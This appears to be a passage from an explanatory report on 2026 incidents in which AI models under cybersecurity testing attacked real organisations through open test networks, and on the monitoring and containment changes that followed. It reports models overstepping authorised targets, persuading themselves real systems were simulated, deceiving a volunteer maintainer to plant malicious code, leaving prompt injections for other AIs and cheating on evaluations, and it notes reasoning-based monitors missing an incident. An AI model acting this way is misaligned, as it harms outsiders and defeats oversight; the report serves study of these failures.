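Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Meta had run the test in a sandbox, an environment designed to isolate the model. According to Meta's explanation in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw in an outside service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague". The statement gives outsiders little basis for judging what the model took its target to be, how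 quickly Meta found the breach or what Meta has changed beyond opening an investigation.

In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026). Google may have known about the hacks much earlier. The case adds to the count of incidents, but there is too little detail for it to help explain them.

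Irregular was involved in the tests at all three developers, so the three cases are not independent evidence of how often test networks are open. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible, because a developer that changes contractors but still doesn't check the network has the same problem.

### When the real world passes for a simulation

In these tests the supposed simulation was the real internet, so there was no fidelity gap like the one that may exist between a driving simulator and the road. The error was to treat real systems as simulated. Good test design makes that error harder to notice, because testers make mock companies realistic so that the results will apply to real ones. As Anthropic points out, a target's realistic appearance is therefore not clear evidence that it is real.

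Once the network is open, the model's conclusion about its setting may be the only remaining safeguard. It can be wrong in either direction.

| | Model concludes that the target is mock | Model concludes that the target is real |
|---|---|---|
| Target is mock | The test measures its ability to attack | It may stop, and the test underestimates its ability |
| Target is real | It attacks an outsider | It stops, or attacks because it assumes it has permission |

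Testers tell the model that everything is simulated so that it won't mistake simulated systems for real ones. If the test network can reach real systems without the testers realizing it, the model is then more likely to treat those systems as simulated too.

Even a model that weighs the evidence correctly can do harm. Suppose 1 test network in 1,000 is open by mistake. The agent sees a sign that appears on every open network, such as a working public website, but realistic mock websites produce the same sign on 1 closed network in 20. In 1,000 tests, the sign appears on the open network and on about 50 closed ones, so the chance that the target is real is only about 2 per cent. The agent would be right to think it is probably in a simulation, but if it attacks whenever it sees the sign, it will hit a stranger's system about once in 51 times. Nobody would accept that from a human tester. The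 agent would have to consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is, and stop to ask. The people who run the test can settle the question more easily by checking the connection.

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as honest mistakes of this kind. It wrote that Claude had believed the targets were simulated, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own behavior. It has since concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

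The main evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run from points in its transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Early in the original run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. In the experiments, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased and its willingness to risk harm to finish a task as reckless.

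The other two models responded differently. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 significantly less likely to proceed, so a clear list of permitted targets might have prevented that incident. The internal model stopped by itself in the original run, and Anthropic first took this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance in the original run.

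Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and wrongly classified the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks where the network traffic goes does not depend on the model's account. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch these behaviours.

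Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but the test cannot measure how often they would wrongly say the same about the real internet, because a safe test has to be run in a simulation, where the statement is true.

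### Open networks and unsanctioned actions

A misconfiguration is a human error that makes a test environment different from what the testers intended. An unsanctioned action is something an agent does that its operators did not authorise. Either can happen without the other, but the Anthropic incidents required both:

P(attack on an outsider) = P(network open) · P(agent attacks | network open)

If 1 test network in 1,000 is open to the internet and the agent attacks in 80 per cent of those cases, 10,000 tests will lead to 8 attacks on outsiders on average. Lowering the agent's attack rate to 30 per cent would reduce that to 3. Checking networks before each test and catching 99 out of 100 open ones would reduce it from 8 to 0.08, whichever model is being tested. This is a strong reason to fix the network first. The check doesn't help in tests that deliberately give the agent internet access.

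The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran such a test in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of seven models on two mock networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The agents used access they already had rather than breaking out of the test environment, so the false assumption was about what they would do with that access.

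In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. The agent also left prompt injections for other AI systems to pick up. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

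According to its blog, on 21 July AISI had published its finding that cheating occurred in all its cyber capability evaluations, so it already knew that agents take routes their testers do not intend. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, but AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

### Why 10 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use

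Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that average depends on which models AISI happened to test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs are also not independent trials. Most of the actions came from one agent's single sustained effort, which left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. One unusual run can therefore increase the number of actions in several later runs, so the usual margins of error don't apply.

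The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had asked the agents to attack something and had not told them to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible within its intended scope. Impossible tasks probably make misbehaviour more likely, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Asking a released model to tidy a spreadsheet differs in all these respects, and the rate of misbehaviour there is probably far lower. But released models do vastly more work than 122 runs, so even a very low rate could produce many incidents. Estimating that rate would require a sample of ordinary tasks with the normal safeguards on.

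### Changes in testing practice

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It has since tightened its test environments and monitoring, and outside partners must meet set requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured challenge that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic admits that its tests of the model's behaviour had never combined these conditions with mixed signs of what was real, and that other gaps probably remain.

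AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved the intended way. It also wants containment that, like the helicopter's partitions, works even if what is inside misbehaves. Even with finer controls, somebody must decide which outside sites are safe. A site that lets agents download tools may also let them publish code or write to strangers.

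Some testing has moved back into simulation. On 28 September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Nobody outside the test was at risk, but the result does not show how the model would behave towards a real volunteer. In October, AISI published an update on its security changes and remaining work, a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, and its view of the technical practices AI developers most urgently need.

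These changes are largely the organisations' own decisions. In a letter about the Meta breach in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. That duty might have shortened the delays considerably, since Anthropic searched its records only after another company had published. It would not have revealed the January break-in by itself, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.
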